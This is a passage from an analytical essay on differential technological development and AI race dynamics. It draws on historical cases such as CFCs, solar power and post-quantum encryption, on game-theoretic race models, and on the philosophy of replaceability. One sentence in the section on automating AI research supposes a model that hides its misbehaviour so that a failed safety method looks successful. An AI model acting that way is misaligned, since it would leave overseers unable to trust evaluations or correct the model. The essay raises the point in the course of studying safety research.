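The treaty may have led to the substitutes, or the prospect of substitutes may have made the treaty possible. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the first explanation by comparing molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. General growth in chemical research should have affected both groups alike, but research and patents on the substitutes rose substantially after the signing compared with the other group. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the treaty led to the substitutes, because the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 might have prompted some of the same research without a treaty.

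The second explanation also has some merit. Falkner (2005) argues that companies limited what politicians could do, because only companies could develop the substitutes and bring them to market. The chemical company DuPont dropped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as negotiations advanced. Chemists already knew of promising molecules, and the prospect of regulation made those molecules worth developing.

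In the CFC case, governments deliberately changed the order in which technologies advanced, holding back one and so bringing forward another. The case also supports the view of Sandbrink and colleagues that the policy can work long after a harmful technology has spread. But many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and a speech quoted by State of the Planet (2016) describes them as thousands of times more potent than carbon dioxide. In October 2016, governments agreed to phase down HFCs too. They could correct the mistake because the harm built up slowly and the treaty allowed amendments.

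#### Solar power

Governments paid for research on solar cells after the oil crises of the 1970s and later subsidised buyers. For example, a German law passed in 2000 guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for 20 years. Chinese manufacturers then expanded greatly to meet demand. Adjusted for inflation, panels that cost more than $100 a watt in the mid-1970s cost less than 50 cents by 2019.

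Sandberg cites a rule of thumb that the price of solar panels falls by 20 per cent each time the total volume shipped doubles. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in volume, the price would have fallen by 89 per cent. If volume drives the price down, early subsidies can start a cycle in which cheaper panels sell better and so become cheaper still. But panels would also sell better if the price had fallen for some other reason, so the link between volume and price doesn't prove that subsidies caused the fall. The stronger evidence is that few German households would have bought panels at the prices of 2000 without the guarantee. Policy almost certainly made solar power cheap sooner, but nobody can say by how many years.

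For much of this period, governments subsidised clean energy without any plan to advance it ahead of a more dangerous technology. At first, they worried that fossil fuels would run out. Climate change became a major motive later, and some governments then tried to make clean energy cheap before warming became severe. They were much less willing to hold back fossil fuels, and global fossil fuel emissions were still rising in 2025.

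#### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. Policy plainly caused this change, but according to Sandberg, the military resented the locks and was slow to install them for many years. He also repeats a claim that officers deliberately set the codes to all zeros. The US Air Force has denied that this happened with its long-range missiles.

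Nobody knows whether the locks prevented a disaster. No one has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but American missile submarines went decades without comparable locks and had no such incident either. The locks also reassured politicians who might otherwise have objected to keeping so many weapons abroad. Sandberg concludes that safeguards often become useless if engineers add them after an organisation has grown used to working without them.

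#### Vaccines and pathogen detection

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine contains instructions for making part of a virus, so developers can adapt it to a new virus by changing the instructions. The Pentagon's research agency began funding the company Moderna's work on mRNA vaccines in 2013, and government scientists learned from another coronavirus, MERS, which protein to target and how to stabilise it. In March 2020 a volunteer received Moderna's Covid vaccine, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines that December, whereas the fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop.

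The early funding clearly helped, but it doesn't explain all of that speed. In the same month, China approved a vaccine made from killed virus, a much older method. Emergency money, large trials and a fast-spreading disease sped up every vaccine. BioNTech, which developed the other mRNA vaccine with Pfizer, had worked mainly on cancer, so some version of the technology would probably have existed without any plan for pandemics.

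The method behind the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines was ready before the pandemic, but the vaccines arrived after well over a million people had died. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and foundations set up in 2017, is deliberately trying to put defence first by cutting vaccine development to 100 days. Governments can also undo such progress, as the US health department did in August 2025 when it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

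Detection improves public health even if nobody ever engineers a virus, so most of its funding subsidises a useful technology. It can still let officials act before the first known harm. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and officials offered boosters to children before anyone was known to be paralysed. In New York State that year, the first sign of the virus was a paralysed man. New York had sewage samples left over from Covid monitoring and a suitable test, but had not yet used them to look for polio. When laboratories then tested the samples, they found that the virus had been there for months.

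#### Encryption before quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US standards agency NIST invited proposals for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024, when nobody had a quantum computer large enough to break the existing encryption. Sandberg considers this a clear example of the policy, and it is probably the purest one here. Governments knew about the danger decades ahead because it followed from mathematics, and hardly anyone stood to lose from better encryption.

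The early start also gave researchers time to find mistakes. In 2022, two researchers used an ordinary computer to break one of the candidates in about an hour, before anyone depended on it.

An encryption standard protects messages only after organisations adopt it. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If an organisation's secrets must last 10 years and it needs 8 years to replace its encryption, it has to start 18 years before such a computer arrives.

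### AI for cyber defence in 2026

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help the people who run the software or people who want to break into it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why defenders might find the flaws first. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford to train a given model, but the biggest spenders can also build better models than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and they could use that lead to find and fix flaws before others have models that can exploit them.

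That interval is short. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Some companies have tried to use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software, deliberately letting defenders use a risky capability first to look for flaws.

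OpenAI's Daybreak proposal would likewise bring AI into defenders' work. *The dual use gap* supports the proposal because quarterly security reviews can't keep up with attackers who use AI, but warns that it doesn't cover everyone who needs defending. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a bank but have nobody to install the fix.

AI can also help prove that software lacks certain flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Human experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4. A proof covers only the property it states. One of the new proofs, for example, rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs,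 for inputs up to a set size. Within those limits, a better model would not help attackers, because there is no flaw of that kind to find.

Events in October showed how small a lead defenders may have. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that fixes came out on 21 October. Word had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the repairs. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation.

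Defenders found these flaws first, which probably prevented a lot of harm. But five days is a short time to judge by, and nobody knows when attackers would have found the flaws unaided. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, so each site stays exposed until its owner installs it.

### Where attack is cheaper than defence

Better defences may not be enough if attacks take far less effort. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues also suspect that biology may favour attackers so heavily that defenders could not stop them even with a superior AI model. In Clancy's model, which he also set out in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations have a lead over small groups,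 but that lead helps less when matching one attack takes many times the effort.

Some defences avoid part of this problem because they work against any germ that spreads through the air. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If air filters halve that number, and masks and staying at home cut the rest by 40 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks. If each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures cut that only to three, and the epidemic keeps growing. Buterin imagines such measures ending a pandemic in 2042, with people using pocket air testers to know when to put on a mask, but all that equipment would have to be installed beforehand.

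*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* raises a different objection, that no technology favours defence in general. The essay defines the offence-defence balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost, so a ratio above 1 favours defence. Each ratio applies to one attacker, one defender and one objective. Suppose country A must spend three times as much to attack country B as B must spend to defend itself, but B can attack A for a sixth of what A would have to spend on defence. Multiplying the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, gives 1/2, and both countries have some reason to strike first.

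If A builds a wall that raises the second ratio to 1, the product becomes 3 and both countries should prefer to defend. But suppose a third country has a contagious biological weapon and has never used it for fear that the disease would spread back. The wall makes that spread less likely, so the country could be tempted to use the weapon.

The example is contrived, but states have had a similar worry. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, partly because a country with good defences might feel safe enough to strike first. The objection applies much less to defences against a lone terrorist, as the essay accepts, because everyone knows in advance who the attacker will be. Vaccines and air filters are therefore safer to develop than defences that rival armies control.

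### Safety work that speeds up the danger

Some protective research also makes the dangerous technology more attractive. The standard example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Researchers worried about AI safety did much to develop the method. It made models less likely to insult people or help criminals, but it also made them far more pleasant to use. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

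In a comment on Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, had addressed charges of this kind in the essay. He thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that safety researchers who avoided everything useful would lack the engineering skill to put later methods into practice.

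The $10 billion figure is a guess, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF. Christiano's point about imitation is plausible and suggests that a popular chatbot would have come anyway, though perhaps later. But OpenAI had released GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's model, two and a half years earlier without starting such a race, so some acceleration from RLHF seems likely.

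RLHF made models safer to use, so it was a safety technology by Sandbrink and colleagues' definition. But whether it was good differential development depends on how far it advanced safety relative to capability. Even research that saves more work on safety than on capability can leave less time to finish the safety work before the dangerous capability arrives. Suppose it saves safety researchers 100 person-years and capability researchers 50. If the remaining safety work consists of steps that must be done in sequence, it may not finish any sooner, while the dangerous capability arrives earlier.

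### Whether AI speeds up safety research as much

Automated AI research could do more than any funder to change whether safety methods or dangerous capabilities come first. Suppose that without it, researchers would develop a reliable safety method in six years and a dangerous capability in eight. If AI speeds up both kinds of research fourfold, the safety method still comes first, but its lead shrinks from two years to six months. If AI speeds up capability research fourfold but safety research only twofold, the capability arrives in two years and the safety method in three.

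Nobody has good measurements of the actual rates. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams. They suspect that safety may be harder to speed up because progress in it is harder to measure. For instance, a model that hides its misbehaviour could make a failed safety method look successful. The security proofs suggest how much a reliable test helps, since a computer could check every step that Claude wrote, but developers have no comparable check on whether a model's goals are good.

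Some protective work might still speed up more than dangerous work does. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that forecasts how and when malicious people might attack. But laws, institutions and worker retraining may not speed up along with research, so they could fall behind even if safety methods kept pace. Chan and colleagues want companies to compare AI's performance on safety and capability research tasks and to survey staff about how much it helps them. Randomised trials of researchers working with and without AI would be more convincing but would take more effort.

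The answer also affects which rules for slowing AI would work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a case where safety research is only a quarter as productive as in its main estimate. In that case, a pause that lets safety research continue lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20.5 percentage points, but a cap on the level of risk at each moment raises it by 20.1 points. The cap raises it because development has to slow so much that a smaller monthly risk lasts for many more months.

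## How one more developer changes a race

A company that fears AI can try to make it safer by joining the race to build it, as Amodei and his co-founders did when they started Anthropic. Whether or not this is morally acceptable, it lowers the risk only if four premises hold:

- Powerful AI is coming whether or not the company builds it.
- The risk depends on who builds it.
- The company would be safer than whoever would otherwise take its place.
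- The company's presence doesn't speed up AI, or make the race more reckless, by more than its caution helps.

Anthropic states the first premise in Claude's constitution, which sets out how its AI model should behave. According to Business Today (2026), the company concludes that safety-focused developers should stay at the frontier instead of leaving it to less cautious rivals.

Amodei defends the second premise by arguing that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The premise could fail if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, because careful developers would then fail just as careless ones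 would. Grace similarly thinks racing is futile if the safety-minded winners can't make their system safe enough.

On the third premise, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But if Anthropic had never existed, American companies such as OpenAI and Google would most likely have taken its place at the frontier, so the argument depends largely on how much safer Anthropic is than they are.

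### What entry has to gain

Let p1 be the risk of catastrophe if the careful entrant wins the race, and p2 the risk if another developer wins. The entrant has a chance q of winning, and its entry adds d to the risk whoever wins. Without the entrant, the risk is p2. With it, the risk is

q × p1 + (1 − q) × p2 + d

Entry therefore lowers the total risk only if

q(p2 − p1) > d

Suppose the risk is 15 per cent if the entrant wins (p1) and 30 per cent if a rival wins (p2), and the entrant has a one in four chance of winning. Its lower risk then reduces the total by 3.75 percentage points, so entry does harm if it adds more risk than that in other ways. The reduction is only an eighth of the total risk, even though the entrant is half as dangerous as its rivals, because the entrant will probably lose.

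Expressing d as an amount of time makes it easier to judge. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, entry does good unless it brings superintelligence forward by more than about 15 months. If research halves the risk every two years, the limit falls to less than five months. If Amodei is right about how much an extra year or two of safety work could achieve, a developer that shortens that time by even a few months does a lot of damage.

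The gain also depends on which rival's chance of winning the entrant reduces. Suppose two rivals, with risks of 20 and 40 per cent, are equally likely to win if the entrant stays out. The gain is 1.25 percentage points if the entrant's one in four chance of winning comes entirely from the safer rival, and 6.25 points if it comes entirely from the more dangerous one.

A careful company may also draw careful people away from its rivals. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about the present one. But he warns that this comparison has to account for what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If they would have gone to the other companies and lowered the risk there from 30 to 26 per cent, founding a separate company would slightly increase the total risk, to 26.25 per cent, even before counting any acceleration.

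### Influence on rivals

A careful entrant might also make its rivals safer. If its presence lowers the risk from a rival's victory by r, the condition becomes

q(p2 − p1) + (1 − q)r > d

With the same numbers, making rivals 5 points safer doubles the gain to 7.5 points, and making them 5 points more dangerous cancels it. Influence on rivals matters even more for a company that is unlikely to win. If the entrant has a one in twenty chance of winning, its own caution adds 0.75 points to the gain, and making rivals 5 points safer adds 4.75.

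Amodei calls good influence of this kind a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that other companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. This is plausible, but Amodei heads the company that benefits from the argument, and a rival's interest in a practice doesn't show how much the practice lowers the risk. Carlsmith adds that AI companies are unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in advanced models and to support regulation, but he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would cripple its business.

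*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a competition in which the leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries. A company or country without a lead would have less to offer in such a trade.

A developer can sometimes influence a race without trying to win it. In one of Grace's models, a developer faces a rival that puts all its effort into capabilities. Unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival would make somewhat worse use of a safe AI. The developer's best choice is to put everything into safety, even though this cuts its chance of finishing first from 50 per cent to zero, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival. If the rival ignored that work, the losing developer would achieve nothing.

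### When racing makes sense

Grace also uses a simple game to question whether developers should race at all. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds gives up 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units instead. On average, a lone builder loses 1 unit, two builders lose 6 each, and a player who abstains while the other builds loses 10. Each player should therefore make the same choice as the other.

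With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and never if it is above 90 per cent. Between those limits, a player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two players who could both have safely abstained may race because each believes the other will build. The numbers are invented, but in such a game, believing that AI is coming anyway can help bring it about.

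### More teams, more enmity, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams, n. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

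A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the benefit is εse/µ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now runs an extra risk ε of disaster when it does. The benefit and the cost balance when

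s = µ/(en)

or at full safety, if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because cutting corners helps less when natural differences in capability are large.

The result depends on what teams know about each other's capability. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The table gives the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

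| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **3** | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| **5** | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2** | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **3** | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| **5** | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A third team can add as much as 33 percentage points of risk, far more than the 3.75 points that the careful entrant gained. But it can lower the risk when capabilities vary a lot and each team knows only its own. If µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, for example, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one.

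The finding about information depends on the extreme assumption that the smallest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow luck to affect who wins. They find that making capabilities public is usually safer than letting each side know only its own, unless a small lead is close to decisive. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn that they are close.

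All the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the same motives, so it doesn't directly describe a careful entrant, but it can be extended to include a third team that always takes full precautions. When µ is 2, two ordinary teams that have an enmity of 1 and don't know any team's capability take full precautions, and there is no risk. Adding the careful team makes winning harder, so the other two cut their safety to about 0.77. The risk rises to about 18 per cent, even though the careful team itself never causes a disaster. When µ is 1, the two ordinary teams already run a 50 per cent risk. If the careful team joins them, it wins only about 4 per cent of the time, and the total risk stays at about 50 per cent.

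A third ordinary team would raise the risk to 33 and 67 per cent in these two races. The careful team does much less harm than that, but it does no appreciable good in either race. In the model, rivals react only to the competition and never copy a safety method, so it leaves out the influence that Amodei relies on. To do good in a race like this, an entrant therefore has to improve its rivals' safety by more than its competition reduces it.

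### When safety research invites more risk

Even if rivals adopt a safety method, it may not lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a new technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a weaker version that it understands better, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

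Making the powerful version of a technology safer lowers the risk of disaster each time a state uses it, but also tempts states to use it more often. In one example, two states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If the powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster per attempt, both states always use it. Above about 20 per cent, there is a stable outcome in which neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use a weaker version if the laggard catches up. A safety advance that lowers the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further advances lower the risk again, because the states already use the powerful version.

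Safety advances are more likely to help when rivals are very hostile, since such rivals take the dangerous option anyway. By the same reasoning, a careful company that publishes a safety method will do more good if its competitors already release their most dangerous models than if they are withholding them for fear of an accident.

A careful leader may also affect the company it overtakes. Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader is safer than a close one if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners. But a hostile laggard that still has a chance may cut corners, which may push the leader to take more risk too. The commercial lead that Karpf points to gives Anthropic more chance to set an example, but it could also give OpenAI more reason to hurry.

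### How quickly others follow

If other developers would soon do the same work anyway, a careful company that joins speeds up AI only a little. Recent evidence shows that followers are close behind. Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best of them on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

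Developers have also been quick to copy a new method. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, four months later, in January 2025 (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*).

A model can match another's test scores without being able to replace it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that R1 was a partial replacement for the leading closed models, and that nobody used it for economically valuable work. On their account, open-weight developers took another year and a half to compete for the most valuable work. They think two open-weight models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

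Such lags also measure how fast developers follow a leader, not how fast they would have advanced without one. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, and it can hire the leader's staff or train on the leader's outputs. Some participants in online debates about AI safety argue that many researchers were trying similar ideas before OpenAI's o1, but that only its success attracted large investments. They also point out that breakthroughs often come from a few people whose approach is unpopular at first, as with OpenAI's early GPT models. One guesses that if just OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had stopped, AI would have arrived 5 to 10 years later.

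Whether that guess is plausible depends on how fast the remaining developers would work once they had caught up. Suppose the leaders stop when they are four years from some capability and the followers are four months behind them. If the followers, after catching up, advance at 90 per cent of the leaders' speed, they reach the capability about nine months later than the leaders would have. At half speed, they reach it more than four years later. For a delay of 5 to 10 years, they would have to advance at only about 30 to 45 per cent of the leaders' speed.

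The lower end of that range seems too slow, because many of the leaders' staff and investors would move to the companies that continued. But a gap of three or four months doesn't rule out a delay of several years, since we can infer little from it about how fast the followers would move with no one to follow. The case for a long delay is much weaker if only one company leaves, because the other leaders would continue and everyone else could still follow them.

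### Partial replacement and short leads

If an entrant stays out, other developers may do only part of the work it would have done. Suppose five years of work remain before superintelligence, and the entrant would add 10 per cent to the research effort. If nobody else would have done that extra work, superintelligence arrives about five and a half months sooner. If others would have done 80 per cent of it anyway, the entrant adds only 2 per cent, and superintelligence arrives about five weeks sooner. The table shows how many percentage points this speed-up adds to the risk in the earlier example, where entry gains 3.75 points.

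| Share of the work that others would have done | Research cuts the risk by a tenth each year | Research halves the risk every two years |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.3 points | 4.5 points |
| **80 per cent** | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

In the table, entry does harm only if nobody would have replaced the entrant and safety research is progressing quickly. However, the table leaves out any effect that entry has on how reckless rivals are, and this effect caused most of the harm in the race models.

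Winning is also less valuable when the winner is easy to replace. If rivals can build a similar system three months later, the world faces the dangers of their systems only three months after a careful developer wins. Suppose two careless developers each build a system with an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 51 per cent. Adding a careful developer whose system has a 15 per cent risk raises the total to 58 per cent. If the careful developer instead replaces one of the careless ones, the total falls to about 40 per cent.

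So the entrant has to displace more dangerous developers or, by winning, protect people from those that come later. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early draft of work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, suggests that much depends on this protection. In its model, the race is more dangerous the more the outcome depends on the losers' precautions, because losers tend to be weaker developers who cut more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's caution.

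The calculation is different for a company that has already joined, because leaving can't undo past acceleration. Whether it should stay depends on how much it will speed up AI from now on, and how much good its remaining chance of winning and its influence can still do. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, even if nobody else does, and turn to advocacy or published safety research. In the earlier example, if the company's chance of winning fell to one in twenty and it had no influence on its rivals, bringing superintelligence forward by more than about three months would make staying do more harm than good.

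## Whether it is wrong to take part if others would do it anyway

A careful company could act wrongly by joining a race even if that lowers the total risk. It might also share the blame for a disaster that would have happened without it. Philosophers have argued over both possibilities since the 1970s, when a standard example was a job in weapons research.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement of his part of a 1973 book, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George declines because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will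 carry on without George, and that the post will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

George has a better excuse than most people who say that someone else would do it, because taking the job would slow the research as well as help his family. Utilitarians, who judge an act by how much wellbeing it produces, should think he obviously ought to accept. Williams thought this answer was wrong.

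Williams was arguing against negative responsibility, the idea that people are responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as well as for what they do. On that view, a rival's enthusiasm for weapons decides how George must spend his working life. In an extract in Warburton's anthology *Philosophy* (2005), Williams accepts that many of a person's wishes can reasonably give way to other people's. But he finds it absurd to expect people to drop the commitments their lives are about whenever someone else's plans change which action would have the best results. He calls this demand an attack on integrity, by which he means acting from one's own convictions.

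Williams thought that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In his other example, a traveller named Jim finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought that accepting was probably right, though not obviously so, and he therefore offered no absolute rule against taking part in something terrible. He insisted that it matters who does the killing, but he didn't say how much it matters when more lives are at stake, and an AI catastrophe could kill far more than 20 people.

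### Glover on small effects and side effects

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out that the weapons scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, would also excuse hired killers and torturers, because somebody would always take those jobs. But he defended the view that an act's total consequences decide whether it is right, so he looked for consequences that the excuse leaves out.

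Some people say their contribution is tiny compared with the problem. Glover thought this was often an illusion of scale. A donation that saves one life doesn't end a famine, but it matters as much as saving a life anywhere else.

Other people say that the effect of what they do is too small to notice. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all the lunches are still gone. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, an act with an unnoticeable effect counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm. He made an exception for cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is certain to win doesn't affect the result.

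Building dangerous AI is more like stealing the beans than casting the surplus vote, because many people each add a little to a risk. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, similarly argued that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If one employee's work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected toll would be about 8,000 lives. An employee who lowered the chance by the same amount would save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

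Glover found "someone else will do it" harder to dismiss and answered it mainly by pointing to the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A chemist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not do. Colleagues who respect the chemist may think worse of weapons work, and the chemist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep deceiving people, and the habit may spread to the rest of their life. Refusals can also start what Glover called a spiral, in which each one makes the next more likely, as when people abandon a falling currency.

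Glover conceded that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work might be justified in taking the job, and George's situation is close to this. The head of a leading AI company is in a very different situation, because rivals, governments and the public all watch what the company does.

Glover rejected the common reply "What if everyone did that?" He argued that a full description of the act includes the fact that someone else would otherwise do it, and that if everyone acted only in those circumstances, the outcome would be no worse. Ignoring that fact can lead to disaster. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because it was the only one that disarmed.

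Glover also thought that Williams gave too much weight to clean hands. In a story from Dostoevsky, an angel pulls a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover could admire a traveller who simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, but not one who reasoned that he must preserve his integrity "even at the cost of nineteen lives".

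### What people do together

Parfit argued that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of each person's act. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person could have saved him by not shooting, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have spared the victim by all acting differently, so bystanders are not included.

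AI companies are more like the two gunmen than like George. Only one person can fill George's post, so if he accepts, his rival does not do that work. The companies all build AI at the same time, and each can say that the others would have been enough to cause the harm.

Another of Parfit's cases supports taking part. Someone has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A second person knows this, and can save somebody else's life only by an act that would kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person should do it, because the victim loses nothing that matters and another person lives. A company that joins a race to reduce a danger others have created would like to claim the same justification, but the second person knows that the man has already drunk the poison. The company is only predicting that others will build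 the technology, and by joining it may help make that prediction come true.

### Full and partial replacement

The philosopher William MacAskill brought replaceability into career advice. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014), he argued that every moral theory should treat making a difference as an important consideration, and that it is often the dominant one in choosing a career. He defended taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, and giving the money away. If someone else would have done the job, the worker adds little harm, but the donations would not otherwise have been made.

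According to a critical post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their money but less responsible for the harm, because they share it with colleagues. The post quotes a Wall Street veteran who thinks the people who packaged mortgages into securities could never give enough to undo the damage, because that would take more "than they have ever made." This doesn't refute MacAskill's argument, which concerns the harm one extra banker adds rather than the harm the whole industry does. But it does matter if Parfit is right that people can be responsible for what they do together.

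It is also harder than it looks to work out who would replace whom. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, showed that one decision sets off a chain of replacements. If George takes the job, his keen rival might go to another weapons laboratory and push the research there. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that had promoted the idea of replaceability, later backed away from its simple form. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that people need much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that replaceability makes their impact low, and that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. This is awkward for a company that hires exceptional researchers and also says that others would have done the same work just as soon.

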